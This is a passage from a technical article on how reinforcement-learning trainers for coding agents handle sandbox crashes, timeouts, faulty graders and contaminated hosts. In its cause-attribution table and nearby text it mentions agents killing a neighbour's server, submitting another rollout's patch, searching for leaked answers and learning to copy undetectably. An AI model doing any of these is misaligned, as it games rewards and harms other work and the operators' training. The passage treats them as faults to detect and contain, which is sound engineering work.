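Regrading takes much less compute, but it corrects only grading faults and needs a saved result. Amazon's trainer has one because it extracts a patch before grading. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a system that runs the tests in the agent's own sandbox and then destroys the sandbox. An operator with that design would need to save the patch or the disk before the sandbox is destroyed. Huang and colleagues explain that DeepSeek's platform can save a sandbox's disk at any point and restore it as a new sandbox.

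The operator should choose which episodes to regrade based on evidence of a fault, not on their reward. For example, if a wrong patch has a 10% chance of passing an unreliable test, regrading every failure once and accepting any pass raises that chance to 19%.

When the model keeps changing while rollouts run, regrading also has to finish before the episodes are too old to train on. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on a large open model trained this way, describes discarding any episode that started with a model version too far behind the current one.

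Dropping the whole group makes sense when too few valid episodes remain for a useful comparison, or when the operator can't tell which rollouts shared an answer. It also discards any valid episodes in the group.

None of these options undoes an update the trainer has already made. To undo one, the operator has to return to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from earlier in training. If a fault began after step 40 and the operator finds it at step 60, going back loses 20 steps. A few random false zeros rarely justify that loss, but a fault that reversed many rewards might, and so might a false pass that the model has learned to repeat. To check for learned behaviour, the operator can run the old and current models in clean sandboxes and compare how often each searches for leaked answers. After going back, the trainer should discard finished episodes that are still queued for the learner,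 because the abandoned model produced them.

### Separating the cause from the victims

A useful test is whether the episode would have ended the same way if it had run alone on a healthy host with the same limits. If so, the result reflects the agent's own work and should count. If not, other rollouts or a host fault changed the result, and the trainer should drop or rerun the episode. The table applies this test to the faults described earlier.

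| Event | Rollout that set it off | Other rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| An agent exceeds its own memory limit when a lighter method would have worked | Count the failure | Unaffected |
| An agent kills a neighbour's server to free a port | Count its result | Drop or rerun |
| Memory use within the agreed limits fills an overcommitted host | Count its result, or rerun it if the kernel killed it | Drop or rerun those that lost a process |
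| An ordinary file search triggers a kernel bug | Drop it and fix the bug | Drop or rerun |
| An agent submits a neighbour's patch | Drop it, or score it zero if the evidence is clear | Count the original solution |

In the third case, no agent is at fault, because the operator promised more memory than the host had. Linux records can help identify this case. For each control group, the kernel counts how often the group reached its own memory limit and how many of its processes were killed because memory ran out. If a sandbox had a process killed without reaching its own limit, the shortage probably came from elsewhere on the host.

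An extra penalty for harming other rollouts on the same host would usually add noise to the reward. The agent normally can't see how many rollouts share the host, so the same action would earn a different penalty each time. Closing the route through which one rollout can affect another is more reliable.

Giving copied episodes a reward of zero discourages copying, but any copies the check misses still earn rewards, so the model may learn to copy in ways the check can't detect. Dropping the copies that the check finds at least stops the trainer from reinforcing them.

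### Why an agent's own crashes should usually count

Suppose an agent can attempt a task in two ways. The heavy strategy loads a whole dataset into memory. It exhausts the sandbox's memory in 20% of runs and succeeds in 70% of the others. The light strategy reads the data in small pieces, always finishes, and succeeds 60% of the time.

If crashes score zero, the heavy strategy averages 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% and scores below the light one. If the trainer drops crashed runs, the heavy strategy averages 70% on the runs that remain, so training favours it. Under the same memory limit, the trained model would still produce a working solution only 56% of the time.

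If 100 rollouts were split evenly between the two strategies, the heavy strategy would produce an average of 28 successes, 12 failures and 10 crashes, and the light strategy an average of 30 successes and 20 failures. The table shows the total advantage for each strategy, calculated by treating the 100 rollouts as one group and without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Treatment of crashes | Heavy strategy | Light strategy |
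|---|---|---|
| Score them zero | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| Drop them | +2.2 | −2.2 |
| Rerun until an attempt finishes | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| Include zeros in the mean, but don't train on the crashed episodes | +4.8 | +1.0 |

Rerunning has the same problem as dropping, because only completed attempts reach the learner. The last row resembles a method in *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trains agents to research questions. When an agent runs out of tokens or turns before answering, the trainer includes a penalty in the group's statistics but doesn't train on that episode. In this example, both strategies have positive totals, but the heavy strategy's is much larger, so training still favours it.

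The heavy strategy would be the better choice only if it crashed in fewer than about 14% of runs. If the trainer drops crashed episodes, the model may shift entirely to the heavy strategy anyway. The success rate among completed episodes would then rise from 64% to 70%, while the true success rate fell from 58% to 56%. The operator can detect this by plotting the share of dropped episodes beside the reward.

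If neighbouring rollouts caused all the crashes, the trainer should drop the crashed episodes rather than score them zero. The heavy strategy would then succeed 70% of the time on a healthy host, and scoring its crashes zero would wrongly favour the light one. If neighbours caused half the crashes, the trainer should drop that half and count the rest. The heavy strategy's success rate would then be 56/90, or about 62%, narrowly beating the light strategy.

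A similar question arises when agents run out of turns or tokens. In a LEGO-RL run, the share of validation attempts in which the agent used up its budget repeating itself without progress rose from 1.6% to 5.4%. Du and colleagues count the verdicts of training episodes that reach turn or token limits. Dropping those episodes would remove the penalty for such repetition.

### Unknown causes and unreasonable limits

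Timeouts are the hardest failures to attribute, because either a slow host or a slow agent can cause them. LEGO-RL excludes episodes that exceed their time limit, which could favour slow strategies just as dropping crashes favours heavy ones. The published results show no clear sign of this. Responses grew longest with OpenHands, which had the fewest exclusions, but the agent programs differ in too many other ways for this comparison to test the effect.

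The operator can replay the agent's commands on an otherwise idle host. If they exceed the time limit again, the failure should count. If they finish with time to spare, other rollouts probably slowed the original run.

When a replay doesn't show what caused a failure, dropping the episode is reasonable as long as such failures are rare and about equally common across strategies. If unexplained crashes end 20% of resource-heavy rollouts and almost no light ones, the agents are probably contributing. The operator should then count further crashes as agent failures until there is evidence of another cause.

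A failure the agent caused shouldn't count if the limit was unreasonable. In Amazon's 22 tasks that ran out of memory at 8 GiB but passed at 16 GiB, a score of zero would train the model away from the reference solution. Yan and colleagues also found that when a grading request left out its time limit, the command service stopped the tests after 300 seconds. The reference solutions passed again when regraded with the intended limit of 1,800 seconds. In these cases, the operator should correct the limit, regrade any saved patches, and keep the task out of training until its reference solution passes.

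A strict limit is reasonable if agents will work under the same limit after training, every rollout has the same limit, and the reference solution stays well below it.

### How current systems handle failures

Amazon's trainer retries failures it recognises as infrastructure faults, and samples again if the retries produce no verdict. Failed tests score zero, as do patches that still don't apply after a recovery step. Retrying and resampling protect against faults that produce a recognisable error, but not against a faulty sandbox that returns normal-looking verdicts, as one did when it gave four wrong zeros.

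LEGO-RL excludes infrastructure failures from both the group's statistics and the update. Its environment setup stops at the first error and reports a setup failure instead of a zero reward. However, during validation at the different server loads described earlier, the system scored lost tasks as zero without retrying them. The framework can regrade suspected false zeros outside the training loop and correct the curve.

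*ClawGym II* (2026) describes a similar exclusion for explicit sandbox failures, such as connection errors or a sandbox that fails to start. The *iCoder-27B* team retries first, then excludes any episode it still can't judge. A group with fewer than two valid episodes produces no update.

*GLM-5* describes recording why each episode failed and excluding those in which the environment collapsed. If more than half the group is still valid, the trainer repeats valid episodes to fill the gaps. Otherwise, it drops the group. With five valid episodes out of eight, it would add three copies, so some episodes would count more than once. On average, this method favours the heavy strategy as much as rerunning does.

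The rule could also hide a serious problem if agents cause the collapses. If each rollout had a 60% chance of crashing its sandbox, the trainer would drop about 83% of groups of eight. The model would learn little from those tasks and get no direct signal to stop causing crashes.

None of the papers on Amazon's trainer, LEGO-RL and GLM-5 isolates how failure handling affects the trained model. *GLM-5* credits the procedure with better stability but gives no comparison without it. Du and colleagues ran each main configuration once, with the exclusions in place. Amazon's paired training runs tested other changes. The closest evidence comes from the KwaiKAT team, which saw fewer training collapses after repairing its sandboxes but did not compare ways of treating affected episodes.

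### Containing a faulty host

The order of containment steps matters. Clearing a cache too early can destroy evidence, and the list of affected episodes keeps growing as long as the host accepts work.

1. **Stop placing work on the host.** Kubernetes can mark a machine as unavailable for new pods while existing ones continue. If rollouts are reading each other's files or damaging a shared service, the operator should stop them too. The trainer should hold back every result from the host that it hasn't yet used. *GLM-5* describes automating part of this for the servers that run the model. They send regular signals, and the system removes unhealthy ones so that retries go elsewhere.

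2. **Preserve the evidence.** Before any restart or cleanup, the operator should save the kernel log, full error messages, the list of running sandboxes, and copies of suspicious files and caches. Automatic deletion has to stop as well, or it may remove the faulty sandbox, as it did at Amazon.

3. **List every episode that overlapped with the fault.** The period should start at the last successful check, because the fault may have begun before the first error. Suppose a host runs 21 rollouts at a time, each lasting 20 minutes, and a fault goes unnoticed for 30 minutes. About 52 rollouts would overlap with it. The list should also include gradings for agents that worked on other hosts, and later episodes that used a cache or saved image from the faulty one. This depends on good records. Yan and colleagues found that an older version of their command service could report a failed command as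 successful, but their records don't show how often it did.

4. **Clear shared caches.** The operator should rebuild them from a clean copy and replace every sandbox on the host, including unused ones waiting in a pool. If the fault reached a package mirror or another outside service, every host that uses it needs the same treatment.

5. **Recheck the host before returning it to use.** The checks from before training should pass, first with one rollout and then with the normal number of neighbours. The operator should also regrade a larger share of the host's first new episodes. If the fault returns, or its cause is still unknown and could affect many rollouts, the host should stay out of training.
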